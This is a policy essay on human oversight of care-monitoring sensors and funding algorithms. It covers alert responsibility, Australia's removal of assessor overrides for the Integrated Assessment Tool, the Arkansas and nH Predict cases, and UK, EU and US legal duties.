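Suppose an operator dismisses a true alert about Mrs Ellis, who goes into hospital two days later. The operator closed the alert in four seconds, according to the log. If the operator had time to ring and didn't bother, she should answer for that. If it was one of 240 alerts that shift, most of them false, the manager who set the workload and whoever chose the alert threshold bear more of the responsibility. Ben Green describes a similar case in Detroit, where police arrested the wrong man after a false facial recognition match. The police chief blamed "sloppy"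 investigative work, although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time.

When someone acts on a false alert, responsibility should depend on what that person could have checked. An operator who rings Mrs Ellis about an infection she doesn't have has done her job, even if the call was a nuisance. A doctor who prescribes an antibiotic based only on the alert has failed to do the job properly, because a doctor can examine her and test her urine. If a social worker ends the evening visit because of a wrong score, she should answer for not asking what happens at bedtime, and so should her managers if they gave her no time to ask.

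Cases where the system raises no alert are the hardest because they leave so little evidence. An investigator can easily find an operator who dismissed an alert, but may never learn that a carer was reassured by the lack of one. For example, a carer finds Mrs Ellis muddled, sees no alert in the app and goes on to her next client. Perhaps the model missed the infection, or the bathroom sensor's battery was flat. The carer should have reported what she saw. But the supplier shares the blame if its screen looks the same for "no change" and "no data", and so does the manager if she has told staff that the sensors will pick up any problem.

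Staff often remain formally responsible whatever the software does. *Psychological safety and perceived risk are associated with emergency nurses’ intention* notes that emergency nurses remain responsible for the final decision on how urgently a patient needs care, and recommends a workplace where they can report problems with AI without fear. The *NAVIGATE‐AI Nursing Framework* adds that nurses should not be solely accountable for the system's limits. A care service could apply this by naming who is responsible for the threshold, the staffing, the equipment and the response to each alert before it switches the sensors on.

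### How to test whether a review is real

Meaningful human involvement requires a reviewer with the competence, information, time and power to change the result. A service can check each of these, instead of relying on a signature:

| Condition | A possible test |
|---|---|
| Independent information | How often did the reviewer speak to the person, or to someone who had seen her, and note a view before opening the score? |
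| Time | How many minutes does a proper check take, and how many does the reviewer have? |
| Competence | When old cases that the software got wrong are mixed into training, how many of the errors do staff catch? |
| Power to disagree without penalty | Does rejecting a result take longer than accepting it, and what happens to staff who reject one and turn out to be wrong? |
| Records of outcomes | What happened after staff overrode a result, after they accepted one, and when no alert came? |

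The competence test follows the Ohio State researchers' advice to test people and software together, including when the software performs badly. Testing only the algorithm would not have shown how sharply the nursing students' performance fell.

The last test matters because the number of overrides, cases where a person replaces the software's result with a different one, means little on its own. Some official guidance treats very rare disagreement as a sign that reviewers are just approving everything. But suppose two operators each get 100 alerts, of which seven are right, and each dismisses 80. One dismisses only false alerts, while the other picks at random and dismisses five or six of the seven people who are ill. Their override rates are identical, and only a record of what happened to the people the alerts were about would show which operator to learn from.

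Small services may need years to collect enough cases, so it would make sense for several to pool their results. Services should also follow up some people who had no alert, to find out how often the system failed to give one when it should have. The nurses and other professionals interviewed for *AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Long-Term Care* wanted similar "learning loops", along with systems that suited clients and carers as well as nurses.

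Requiring a written reason for every override would provide useful records, but a tired operator would then find it easier to agree with the score. A service could avoid this by asking for one line whether the operator agrees or overrides, such as "rang her, niece staying" or "rang her, sounds muddled". A reviewer who has phoned the person and written the line still can't make the decision if the software doesn't let them change the result, as happened when Australia removed the override from its aged care assessments.

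## What happens when staff cannot overrule the algorithm?

Since 1 November 2025, Australian assessors have had no power to increase the home care that software allots to an older person, even if they think it is too little. The software, called the Integrated Assessment Tool (IAT), is a digital questionnaire with fixed rules that turn the answers into a level of government funding. It uses no sensors or machine learning. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing, which runs it, does not consider it AI, according to The Medical Republic's *DoHDA nitpicks ‘AI’ v ‘algorithm’ rather than answer the question*.

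The case still matters for monitoring because it shows what happens when staff lack only the authority to decide. In most experiments on human review, people could reject the software's advice but often failed to do so when it was wrong. The Australian assessors have spoken to the older person and may see exactly what the software got wrong, but they can't act on it. A council could likewise bar staff from overruling a risk score from sensors.

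### From an interview to a funding level

An assessor visits or telephones the older person and asks about health, mobility and circumstances. The questionnaire includes 11 validated tests for problems such as memory loss, depression and incontinence, and the assessor uses whichever apply. Two algorithms then process the answers.

The classification algorithm follows section 81-10 of the Aged Care Rules 2025 and assigns one of eight levels of ongoing support. The levels range from A$10,731 to A$78,106 a year, according to Hindustan Times' *Australia’s aged care algorithm is under fire. At last, someone’s listening*. A person placed one level too low loses between about A$5,300 and A$20,000 of care a year. The priority algorithm determines how urgently the person should get that funding from Support at Home, the national programme that pays for the care, so someone can get the right level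 and still wait too long for it.

Under the Aged Care Act, an official called an assessment delegate formally approves the services and sets the level, but must use the method in the rules, which is the algorithm. Suppose Mrs Ellis lived in Brisbane, and her assessor saw her holding on to the wall all the way to the bathroom. The assessor could record this, but if the rules gave it too little weight, neither the assessor nor the delegate could move her from level 3 to level 4.

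The best way to build such rules would be to assess many people, record the care they then received and check how well they did. The Hindustan Times article, a critique of the tool, finds no public evidence that anyone did this. Instead, experts used people's answers to estimate how much support they would need. The article also argues that errors in the 11 tests compound when the tool combines them, though independent errors can partly cancel out. Because the levels have sharp boundaries, even a small error can place someone a whole level too low.

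### How assessors lost the override

Early guidance said assessors would be able to override the algorithm. The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for* reports that a Senate inquiry heard the decision to remove this power was made in the lead-up to the 2024–25 budget. That budget came in May 2024, about 18 months before the new system started.

The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *FOI 26-2690 documents related to the Integrated Assessment Tool* (2026), released under freedom of information law, include internal plans to publish a revised manual on 31 October 2025, the day before the change. The manual kept the override for some short-term help, such as end-of-life care, and for moves into residential care. Assessors were told not to use the override to change someone's level of ongoing home support, such as from level 3 to level 4.

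The department called this a clarification in its talking points for calls to assessment organisations. A few lines later it used the words "now limited", which are more accurate.

The papers also include a review by the consultancy Taylor Fry of data from a 2023 trial of the questionnaire, in which assessors completed 22,002 assessments over three months. Taylor Fry mainly considered whether the data were good enough to build a system that would run alongside human funding decisions in its first year. The review did not cover whether the system could replace the human decision-maker. Taylor Fry also advised that it would be prudent to run such a system for a period before it directly affected funding.

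Some of the tests had few results. Fewer than 3 per cent of participants, or about 660 people, took each of the incontinence and depression tests, probably because most did not meet the criteria for them. Assessors also rarely used the memory tests in the first half of the trial, until the department reminded them. The department's talking points later cited "over 22,000 assessments" as the basis of the algorithm, but the number of assessments doesn't show that the resulting funding levels were right.

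### The government's case for consistency

The department argues that aged care money is limited and that standard rules share it out consistently and equitably. Aged Care Minister Sam Rae told parliament in February 2026 that the algorithm "does not replace assessor input", because it relies on what assessors record (HelloCare, 2026).

Consistency is a good reason to use fixed rules. If assessors chose the level themselves, two people with the same needs could get different amounts because one assessor was more generous or one family argued harder. The research that began with Paul Meehl also found that formulas usually predict at least as well as professionals, but it compared both with actual outcomes. Without a similar check on the IAT, that research is much weaker support for preventing staff from overruling this formula.

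Fixed rules only guarantee that the same answers produce the same level. Two assessors can still describe the same person differently, and removing the override may make this worse, because an assessor who is sure that a level is too low has a reason to go back and make the answers sound more serious. It isn't clear how often this happens, if at all, but it would do more damage than an override because it would corrupt the data and hide a disagreement that an override would have recorded for the department to study.

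Cost is probably part of the reason too. If assessors moved 10,000 people up one level, funding would rise by between A$53 million and A$200 million a year. Most overrides would probably raise a person's level, because assessors meet the person who needs help and not the people further back in the queue. The decision came just before a budget, which fits this explanation but doesn't prove it.

A government is entitled to limit its spending, but it could do so while still letting staff correct mistakes on the spot. For example, it could require a second clinician to approve each override and publish the number of overrides in each region. That would keep much of the consistency and show where the rules were going wrong.

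### Complaints, reviews and people who decline quickly

Liao, in *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway*, reports 989 requests for review since November 2025, compared with 170 in all of 2024–25 under the old system. If the count runs to early June, the monthly rate was about ten times as high.

By early June, the department had finished with 606 of the requests:

| Outcome | Requests |
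|---|---|
| The person withdrew the request | 215 |
| The department varied or set aside the decision | 132 |
| The department found that the request had no legal standing | 102 |
| The department confirmed the decision | 92 |
| Not explained in the published figures | 65 |

The department changed 59 per cent of the 224 decisions that it either confirmed or changed on review. That rate can't be applied to all results, because people with a strong case are more likely to ask for a review, and some decisions may have changed because of new information. If assessments continued at the 2024–25 rate of just over 200,000 a year, fewer than one person in 100 asked for a review. Many of the others may have been content with their result, but some may have been too ill or tired to challenge it, or unable to tell which answer had lowered their level.

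Individual cases suggest that the tool works poorly for people whose condition gets worse quickly. In a case described in SocialMag's *Aide à domicile* (2026), a family told the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, that their mother faced a wait of ten to eleven months despite having a progressive neurological disease and considerable needs. The tool also repeatedly underrated the urgency of motor neurone disease, which gradually paralyses people. A clinician who sees someone with this disease walking in March knows that they may need a hoist by winter. An override would help here because a score based mostly on how the person is managing in March will miss this.

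In *Ombudsman probe must go further on Aged Care algorithm* (April 2026), the charity MND Australia warned that complaints were only part of the problem and called for an investigation of the algorithm itself. Lynda Henderson, who helped to design the tool, said she felt "fury" at what it had become.

It is harder to tell how much of the wider harm the algorithm causes. The Inspector-General of Aged Care's *Submission to the Support at Home program Senate inquiry* (2026) lists flaws in the IAT, long waits, co-payments and higher prices among the things that are "all too often accelerating decline". HeadTopics' *Senate Report Calls for Human Override of Support at Home Algorithms* reports that more than 106,000 people were waiting for their approved level of help on 30 June 2026, and that figures from earlier in the year showed more than 6,400 had died while waiting for funding. Both figures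 cover the whole programme. A better algorithm could have put the people with the most urgent needs first, but ending the queue would still have required more money and carers.

### The government's responses, in order

Pressure for an override grew during the first half of 2026. Anne Ruston, the opposition's spokeswoman on health and aged care, introduced a bill that would let qualified assessors change results they judged wrong. It would also require decision letters to explain how the tool was used, and give people assessed since 1 November 2025 a right to reassessment if they believed their result was wrong. The Senate passed the bill, although Labor opposed it. *Backtracking Minister promises to act on human oversight of home care algorithm* (Egan, 2026) reported on 2 July that Rae had since promised a new layer of human oversight. The bill had not become law by late October.

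The government instead made a series of smaller changes:

| Date in 2026 | Response | What it gave assessors |
|---|---|---|
| 3 June | A priority pathway for people with motor neurone disease | A faster route for one diagnosis |
| July | A route for referring complex cases to the department | A way to question a result, but no power to replace it |
| 6 October | Publication of information about the classification algorithm | A better view of the rules |
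| 16 October | Announcement of a further review route for some decisions | Nothing immediately: the government expects a route for exceptional circumstances to open in January 2027 |
| By 26 October | Announcement of an independent review of both algorithms | Nothing immediately: the report is due in the first half of 2027 |

Under the July route, assessors can change what goes into the system, but the algorithm still produces the level. Changing the inputs helps when an answer was wrong, but not when every answer was correct and the rules undervalue the person's needs. The pathway for motor neurone disease has a similar limit, since a person with a rarer disease that progresses just as fast would have to wait for the government to recognise it.

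Publishing the rules could be the more useful change, because outsiders could test the rules on invented cases and find answers that the rules weight too lightly. But outsiders would need enough detail to reproduce real results, and by late October it was not clear that they had it.

### What the Ombudsman and the Senate committee found

In a report published on 26 October 2026, Commonwealth Ombudsman Iain Anderson found that the department had administered the aged-care assessment system unreasonably, according to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026). The law did not let assessors replace a result, even one they judged clinically inappropriate. Anderson also concluded that the department had not understood key parts of the legal framework it created, and might still not, as Orange City Life's *Watchdog urges human touch to veto aged care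 decisions* reports.

The department defended the tool by citing the 22,000 trial assessments and more than 200,000 assessments from 2024–25, which it had used to adjust the algorithm. Anderson replied that the trials and consultations involved earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation. The department had tested the questions but not the arrangement in which the algorithm's answer was final, which largely reconciles its defence with the critics' complaint that nobody had tried out the algorithm before it began deciding funding.

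The department had also not checked that all assessors held the clinical qualifications its contracts required, according to UA.News' *Australian ombudsman calls elderly care algorithm unfair*. This gives the government its best argument against a simple override, because an unqualified assessor might replace a sound result with a bad one. But the argument is weak, because the department was responsible for checking qualifications and the algorithm also depends on what these assessors record.

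Anderson also found that the department had not followed two recommendations from the royal commission on Robodebt, an earlier government scheme that used automation to calculate welfare debts and got many wrong. The first was to give people affected by an automated decision a plain explanation and a way to challenge it, and to publish the rules and algorithms behind it. The second was to have a watchdog check how agencies automate their decisions.

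The investigation did not measure how often the algorithm's results were clinically wrong. Anderson said that many outcomes were inappropriate, but this is best read as a conclusion from complaints and other evidence. His case for an override does not depend on a high error rate. If the algorithm were right 95 per cent of the time, 200,000 assessments a year would still produce 10,000 wrong results.

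He made ten recommendations, including a law that would let delegates substitute their own decision when a result is clinically inappropriate or not in the person's best interests. He doubted that the July referral route was enough. The department "noted" the recommendation and pointed to its narrower process for complex cases.

In November, a Senate committee went further in its interim report on Support at Home. One of its 19 recommendations was to change the law immediately to allow an override at the point of assessment. Senators from several parties argued that the algorithms often underestimate people's needs. The senators had no measured error rate either, and some had been campaigning on the issue for months. But the Greens chair, Penny Allman-Payne, and the opposition both wanted a person to have the final say. The committee was also concerned that the government's new arrangements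 for complex cases gave assessors too little flexibility, according to HeadTopics' *Senate Recommends Review of Aged Care Co-Payments and Algorithm Oversight*.

The debate around the report complicated the argument about cost. Rebekha Sharkie, a crossbench MP, told parliament that the government had underspent by A$1.4 billion in the previous financial year, several times the cost of the 10,000 upward moves imagined above. Rae blamed providers for expanding more slowly than expected. If he is right, a higher level might not have given anyone more care straight away. But Ageing Australia, an industry body, said providers could have looked after another 30,000 people.

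### Arkansas and nH Predict

In 2016, Arkansas similarly changed how it set hours for home care funded through Medicaid, the American public insurance for people on low incomes. Nurses had used their own judgement to set each person's weekly hours. Under the new system, they entered answers to questions, and an algorithm put each person in a group with a fixed number of hours. Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy, went from 56 hours a week to 32. Legal challenges later exposed an error in how the software handled cerebral palsy.

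In *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2017), the state's Supreme Court upheld a temporary block on the system, and a lower court struck the rule down the following year. The state lost because it had not given the public proper notice of the change. The case was easier to win because Dobbs's lawyers did not have to prove how often the algorithm was wrong. But winning on these grounds leaves a state free to bring in another algorithm, as long as it gives proper notice.

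Staff had formal power to disagree with nH Predict, software that estimates how long a patient will need care in a nursing home or similar facility after leaving hospital. naviHealth, a company owned by UnitedHealth Group, used it for patients in Medicare Advantage, the private version of public health insurance for older Americans. In *Estate of Gene B. Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*, a lawsuit filed in November 2023, patients and families allege that the insurer pressed its staff to stay close to the estimates and used them to end payment too early. UnitedHealth says the tool is a guide and does not make coverage decisions.

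In February 2025, a federal judge in Minnesota dismissed several of the claims but allowed those for breach of contract and breach of good faith to go ahead, without deciding whether the allegations were true. The plaintiffs also allege an error rate of about 90 per cent, based on how often denials were reversed on appeal. This figure has the same weakness as the Australian review figures, because people who appeal are not typical of everyone who was refused.

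A 2024 US Senate investigation gives some support to the wider complaint. UnitedHealthcare, the group's insurance arm, refused 10.9 per cent of requests for care after a hospital stay in 2020 and 22.7 per cent in 2022, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Medicare Advantage plans 'intentionally using prior authorization to boost profits'*. During those years the company was automating its reviews, partly through naviHealth. Skilled Nursing News' *U.S. Senate Subcommittee Raises Alarm Over Medicare Advantage's Denial of Post-Acute Care* (2024) reports that internal documents linked the automation to faster reviews and more refusals. This evidence is suggestive, but it can't separate the software's effect from that of the company's other policies. UnitedHealthcare said that the report mischaracterised its clinical practices and ignored official criteria that required closer scrutiny of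 this care.

The investigators also cited press reports that much of the pressure on staff in the industry was informal, so it is unlikely to appear in company records. When a manager asks an employee why they keep departing from the algorithm's prediction, the employee can lose the ability to override it in practice, even if the manual still allows it.

### Overrides, appeals and money

An override can help people who would never appeal. In Australia, perhaps one person in 100 asked for a review, and patients or their doctors appealed fewer than 10 per cent of Medicare Advantage refusals in 2022. An assessor who can correct a result during the visit spares an ill person months of exchanging letters. Appeals are still necessary, because assessors can also be wrong, and staff under pressure may not overrule the algorithm even when they can.

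Australia's ban has the advantage of being visible. Critics could point to a sentence in the manual, and the Senate could vote to reverse it. The American plaintiffs have to prove what managers expected of their staff, which is much harder. A service that allows overrides would therefore also have to protect the staff who use them.

Overrides and appeals don't add money to a fixed budget. If an assessor moves one person up a level, someone else may wait longer without knowing why. That is a reason to set money aside for corrections, or to decide openly who waits, but it doesn't justify leaving someone at a level the assessor can see is wrong.

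Much of this does not apply to an alert about Mrs Ellis's bathroom visits. The alert doesn't set her legal entitlement to anything, and an operator who doubts it can ring her within minutes. The errors also differ, because Australian assessors start with answers that the older person can usually check, whereas a motion sensor may have counted her niece's bathroom visits as hers. The share of Australian decisions changed on review therefore doesn't show how often sensor alerts are wrong.

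The comparison becomes much closer if a council uses a sensor-based score to set her care package. The council would first need to decide whether her social worker can depart from the score, and which budget pays for the extra visit if the social worker does.

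## What do the law and official guidance require?

English law limits what a council can do with a sensor-based score, although no single statute covers monitoring. The duties come from human rights law, data protection law, product safety law and care regulation. Each binds different people, and most barely apply to a daughter who buys the sensors herself.

### Respecting private life and the home

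Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects private and family life, home and correspondence. The Human Rights Act 1998 makes it unlawful for UK public authorities, including councils and NHS bodies, to breach that right. Section 73 of the Care Act 2014 extends this duty to registered care companies when they give personal care that a council arranges or helps to pay for. If Mrs Ellis arranges and pays for her care herself, neither the care company nor her daughter owes her this duty.

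A public authority can interfere with the right if it has a proper legal basis and a legitimate aim, such as protecting health, and if the interference is proportionate. In 2020, the Court of Appeal found that South Wales Police had breached Article 8 by using live facial recognition without a proper legal basis, because its policies left officers too much discretion over whom to look for and where. A council that lets each practitioner decide who gets a bedroom sensor and who sees the data could have a similar problem.

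UK courts judge proportionality by asking four questions, which the Supreme Court set out in *Bank Mellat* in 2013. Suppose Mrs Ellis has fallen twice while getting out of bed, and once lay on the floor for three hours. The council proposes a bedroom camera whose feed the monitoring centre can view at any time.

1. **Is the aim important enough to limit a right?** Yes. Three hours on the floor can do serious harm.
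2. **Does the measure serve the aim?** Partly. An operator would see a fall at once, but her daughter lives 20 minutes away, so help would still take 20 minutes.
3. **Would something less intrusive do?** A bed mat could send an alert once she has been out of bed for 15 minutes. Help would then arrive after about 35 minutes. The mat would also send false alerts on nights when she sits up in the lounge.
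4. **Is the balance fair?** Compared with the mat, the camera saves 15 minutes after a rare event. In return, strangers could watch her undress and sleep every night.

On these facts, the camera fails at the third or fourth question. A camera might pass if the person had seizures that needed attention within a minute or two, or if Mrs Ellis had tried the mat and asked for the camera instead. Even then, the council should consider making the picture viewable only after an alert, keeping no recording and setting a date to review the camera's use.

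### Protecting health data

Data protection law binds the controller, usually the council or care company, and in some respects the suppliers that process data for it. To use health data, a controller needs both a lawful basis and a further condition, such as explicit consent or the provision of health or social care by people with a duty of confidentiality.

An infection score based on bathroom sensor time stamps is almost certainly health data, even though the time stamps themselves may not be. Hunton's *UK ICO Publishes Report on Data Protection Expectations for AI-Enabled Online Advertising* summarises the regulator's view that even an uncertain inference can fall into the protected category when an organisation uses it to infer or act on a sensitive characteristic. That report concerns advertising, but the legal category is the same, so a supplier can't avoid the rule by describing its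 score as a guess.

The controller must carry out a data protection impact assessment before starting any processing that is likely to put people's rights at high risk. The law names large-scale use of health data as one such case. The assessment must cover why the processing is necessary and proportionate, what could go wrong and what the controller will do about it. If a high risk remains, the controller must consult the ICO before the processing starts. The controller does not have to publish the assessment, so Mrs Ellis may never see it.

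The law exempts purely personal or household activity. A daughter who uses an app to check on her mother is probably exempt, but the company that runs the app is not.

### Keeping a person in significant decisions

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects. It allows them only where a contract requires them, a law authorises them or the person explicitly consents. In the *SCHUFA* case of 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score can be such a decision if a lender draws strongly on it. The same reasoning could apply to a score used to decide someone's care, even when a council officer signs the decision letter. Proposals to amend the GDPR were still under negotiation when the AI Act changed this summer, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into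 force, amending the AI Act*.

The UK now has its own rules on automated decisions. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, new Articles 22A to 22D replaced Article 22 on 5 February 2026, but they do not apply to earlier decisions. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes this as a shift from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards". An organisation that lets software make a decision must now tell people about it, let them comment on it and contest it, and provide a human review on request.

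Tighter conditions still apply to decisions based even partly on health data, so the looser rules help care monitoring less than they first appear to. The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) explains that the organisation needs either explicit consent, or both a substantial public interest condition and a contract or law that makes the decision necessary or authorises it. These requirements would apply to a council that let software use infection scores to cut a care package.

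All of this applies only if the software makes a significant decision about a person without meaningful human involvement. The ICO wants a reviewer to be trained to understand the system's limits, to consider the relevant data, and to have the authority to change the result. The review must come before the decision takes effect, and the organisation should keep a record of it.

One of the ICO's examples is close to an ordinary sensor alert. A clocking-in system flags an employee's lateness, and an HR manager looks at the data and issues a warning. The ICO treats this as a human decision. By the same reasoning, the operator who reads about five bathroom visits and rings Mrs Ellis is making the decision herself. A telephone call is also unlikely to count as a significant effect. Small changes to the service could alter the answer:

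| What happens | Likely position under the ICO's draft |
|---|---|
| An operator reads the alert and rings Mrs Ellis | Outside the rules |
| Software closes low-scoring alerts unread | Possibly inside, if a missed illness counts as a significant effect on her |
| A manager samples one in 20 of the closed alerts | No different for the other 19, because spot checks are not enough |
| A social worker clicks "accept" on ending a visit, with no time to read the data | Probably inside, because the review is a token one |
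| Software ends the visit and a person reviews it if she complains | Inside, because the review comes too late |

The last row depends on the difference between two similar terms. In the ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?*, "human involvement" comes before a decision and can take it outside the rules, while "human intervention" is the review that someone can request afterwards.

The draft also applies the rules when staff only enter data and software then makes a significant decision. An English council that copied Australia's ban on overriding the funding level therefore could not count its assessors' interviews as human involvement. It might instead argue that the software makes no decision, because the Australian tool uses fixed rules and the ICO does not count merely applying a rule that a person has already set as a decision by the system. But the ICO's example of applying such a rule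 is a shop accepting certain payment cards. Care funding is much closer to one of its examples of automated decision-making, the automatic evaluation of someone's benefit entitlement, though a court might have to settle the point.

This guidance was still a draft in early December 2026. The ICO consulted on it from 31 March, and its *Technology* page lists the final version for "Winter 2026". In late November, Society for Computers & Law's *This week's Tech-law round-up* described the guidance on automated decisions as forthcoming. The guidance will feed into a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions, according to the ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026). The Articles are already in force, so a council can't wait for the final guidance before complying.

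An alert outside these rules is still personal data, so Mrs Ellis can ask for a copy and have it corrected if it wrongly attributes activity from her niece's visits to her. She does not, however, have the specific right to have a person reconsider an automated decision.

### Making sure the software is safe

Manufacturers also have a duty under the UK's Medical Devices Regulations 2002, which treat software as a medical device if its maker intends it for purposes such as diagnosing, preventing or monitoring disease. The maker's labels, instructions and advertising help to establish that intention. Two products that use the same motion sensor could therefore be classified differently. Software that shows a family when their mother is up and about is probably not a medical device, but software sold to detect urinary infections very probably is.

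Fall prediction is harder to classify. The legal definition covers preventing disease, and diagnosing, monitoring or treating an injury, but it does not mention preventing an injury. A supplier that promises "fewer falls" therefore has a better argument that the rules do not apply to its product than one that claims to detect a gait disorder, even if both products analyse the same data on how people walk.

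The maker of a medical device must show that it is safe and performs as claimed, and must report serious incidents. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) enforces these rules. It has also set up a national commission to review how the UK should regulate AI in healthcare, so the rules may change.

### Human oversight under the EU's AI Act

The EU AI Act adds duties for "high-risk" systems. It does not bind an English council that uses a system in the UK, but a British supplier that sells such systems in the EU must comply. Monitoring software can count as high-risk in two main ways.

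The first is as a medical device, or a safety component of one, that needs an independent assessment before sale. EU rules generally require this assessment for software that informs diagnosis or treatment. The second is through the list of sensitive uses in Annex III of the Act. The list includes systems that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for essential services, or to reduce or withdraw them. The Act's recitals mention services for dependency and old age. A score that sets Mrs Ellis's care package would therefore fit this description, though a plain count of her bathroom visits that an operator uses to decide whether to ring probably would not.

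A system can remain in this category even if a person reviews its output. Legal 500's *AI In HR* (2026) reports that the European Commission's draft guidance considers how much a system actually influences employment decisions, even if a person formally makes them. If the Commission applies the same approach to care, a risk score reviewed by a social worker would still be high-risk in Ireland, while an identical score in the UK could fall outside the rules on automated decisions because of that review.

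Article 14 requires the maker of a high-risk system to design it so that people can understand its limits, watch for automation bias, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. These duties come close to the idea of meaningful human involvement, but they leave a large gap because the Act's recitals exclude software that only carries out rules written by people. A funding algorithm like Australia's might therefore not count as AI, however much it affected someone's care.

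These oversight duties have not started. An amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed them. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) gives the new dates:

| Type of system | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| Annex III uses, such as deciding eligibility for public services | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

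High-risk systems on the market by then are generally exempt until someone significantly changes their design, although a separate rule covers systems meant for public authorities. Suppliers therefore have some reason to launch early and avoid significant design changes afterwards.

Since 2 August 2026, the AI Act has required organisations that use emotion recognition to tell the people exposed to it, according to Mondaq's *AI Act Implementation*. This rule could cover a microphone system that judges distress from someone's voice. It would not cover software that scores pain from someone's face, because the Act's recitals treat pain as a physical state, not an emotion.

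### Running a safe care service

In England, the Care Quality Commission (CQC) regulates health and care providers. Its *Artificial intelligence in health and social care* (2026) applies existing regulations to AI, including those on dignity, consent, safe care and good governance. AI may support human decisions but not replace them. Providers must monitor its outputs, tell people what part it plays in their care and offer a non-digital alternative to anyone who needs one. VODG, which represents charities that support disabled people, stresses that providers must already follow these regulations.

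The CQC does not assess or approve particular products, and it does not normally regulate companies that supply sensors but provide no regulated care. The care provider is accountable for equipment that it may lack the expertise to test.

The government has added two sets of guidance this autumn. The first, which the Department of Health and Social Care published on 29 September, is for care providers. It lists several advantages of sensors: they can track movement, sound and vital signs, detect changes in gait and spare people intrusive checks at night. Its section on sensors links to two success stories, including one about a home that reports 84 per cent fewer falls, but gives no error rates. It also credits these systems with a capability "to think independently", which is unhelpful wording for a carer who needs to question an alert.

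The guidance says there is limited evidence that care plans written by generative AI can be truly personal. It tells providers that a member of staff must check these plans, but its section on sensors doesn't tell them to check an alert before acting on it.

The Department for Education published the second document, *Artificial intelligence (AI) in social care* (2026), jointly with the Department of Health and Social Care on 20 November. It covers children's and adults' services and is mainly for councils, though its principles extend to other care organisations. Isabelle Trowler, the chief social worker for children, says it keeps professional judgement central and that organisations must take responsibility for governing AI. This makes the organisations that decide on buying and staffing accountable, as well as the practitioner who signs.

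The Department of Health and Social Care's *New AI guidance to cut paperwork and free more time for care* (2026) gives examples of AI used for notes, translation and advice for staff, but none involving sensors. It reports that an AI tool in Swindon cut the average assessment conversation from an hour and a half to 30 minutes. The department presents this as time saved, but for someone like Mrs Ellis, the lost hour may have been a social worker's best chance to find out why her nights look calm.

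The November guidance is explicitly non-statutory, and the September guidance creates no new legal duties. A council does not break the law or become liable for damages just by departing from them, but any data protection duty they repeat is still binding. In a dispute, a court might ask why a council ignored relevant national guidance, and an ombudsman could use it as a standard of good practice.

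### When an American family buys the device

In the United States, legal privacy protection depends heavily on who supplies the equipment. The main federal health privacy law, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), covers health insurers, providers that bill electronically and the companies that handle data for them. HIPAA will normally protect the readings if a hospital sends Mrs Ellis home with a radar unit, but normally not if her daughter orders the same unit online. A home care agency that takes only private payments may also fall outside the law.

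The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can still act against companies that mislead customers or treat their data unfairly. In 2023, it accused Ring, Amazon's home camera company, of letting staff and contractors view customers' private videos. One employee had allegedly watched thousands of recordings of women, from cameras in places such as bedrooms and bathrooms. Ring agreed to pay $5.8 million. Washington State's My Health My Data Act goes further than federal law by covering health inferences drawn from other data and letting people sue.

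Several states have separate laws on cameras in care homes. In Illinois, a resident may put a camera or audio recorder in her room at her own expense, with a sign at the door. If she can't understand the decision, certain relatives or representatives can consent for her, unless she has objected. Any room-mate must also agree, and may insist that the camera points away from her or records no sound. The home must not retaliate against a resident for using a camera or recorder.

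The Illinois rule on objections gives a woman with dementia a clearer veto than English best-interests law does. But the Illinois law covers only cameras and audio recorders that residents choose to install, so it doesn't apply to a radar unit that records no pictures or sound, or to a monitoring system that the home runs for its own purposes.

### Binding rules or flexible guidance?

One argument for binding rules is that they would help those with the least power to negotiate. Mrs Ellis can't make a council follow guidance, and a small care company can't make a supplier publish its error rates. A legal duty would also stop careful suppliers from losing business to cheaper rivals that skip the testing.

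Voluntary practice looks uneven so far. The ICO (2026), in its draft impact assessment for the new guidance, cites evidence that organisations apply meaningful human involvement inconsistently. Eichler (2026), in *Call for stronger governance of AI transcription in social work*, reports on an Ada Lovelace Institute study based on interviews with 39 social workers in 17 councils. The study found no clear consensus on who was responsible for overseeing AI transcription, and staff probably also disagree about who should check risk scores.

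Flexible guidance has advantages. Monitoring ranges from a door sensor to a model that predicts infection, and a rule strict enough for the model would be too strict for the sensor. Ministers can also revise guidance in months. The discussions that Lacey summarises were part of a project to identify new uses and risks of AI in adult social care and inform future guidance.

Both sides can cite the AI Act. Legislators chose detailed binding rules, then postponed them partly because the technical standards were late. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Act's requirements for high-risk systems are too demanding and that the amendments only delayed the problem. Supporters of binding rules could reply that the delay came from trying to specify everything. A short law could require, without any technical standard, that a named person with the power to decide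 otherwise examine the case before anyone loses care because of a score.

Guidance is probably enough for ordinary alerts, provided that someone tracks how often the alerts are wrong. The argument for legislation is much stronger when a score can lead to a person receiving less care, because the organisation that writes the local policy also saves money when care is reduced.

### Has anyone enforced these duties?

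Enforcement specifically against care monitoring is hard to find. The ICO fined Advanced £3.07 million over security after a data theft, but the case did not address whether a service had collected too much data or whether staff relied too heavily on a score.

Breaking the rules on automated decisions can lead to large penalties. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) connects an €825 million fine against Uber with Article 22. But a ride-hailing company has many workers with a shared grievance and a reason to organise, while an older woman whose evening care visits have ended may not know that software was involved.

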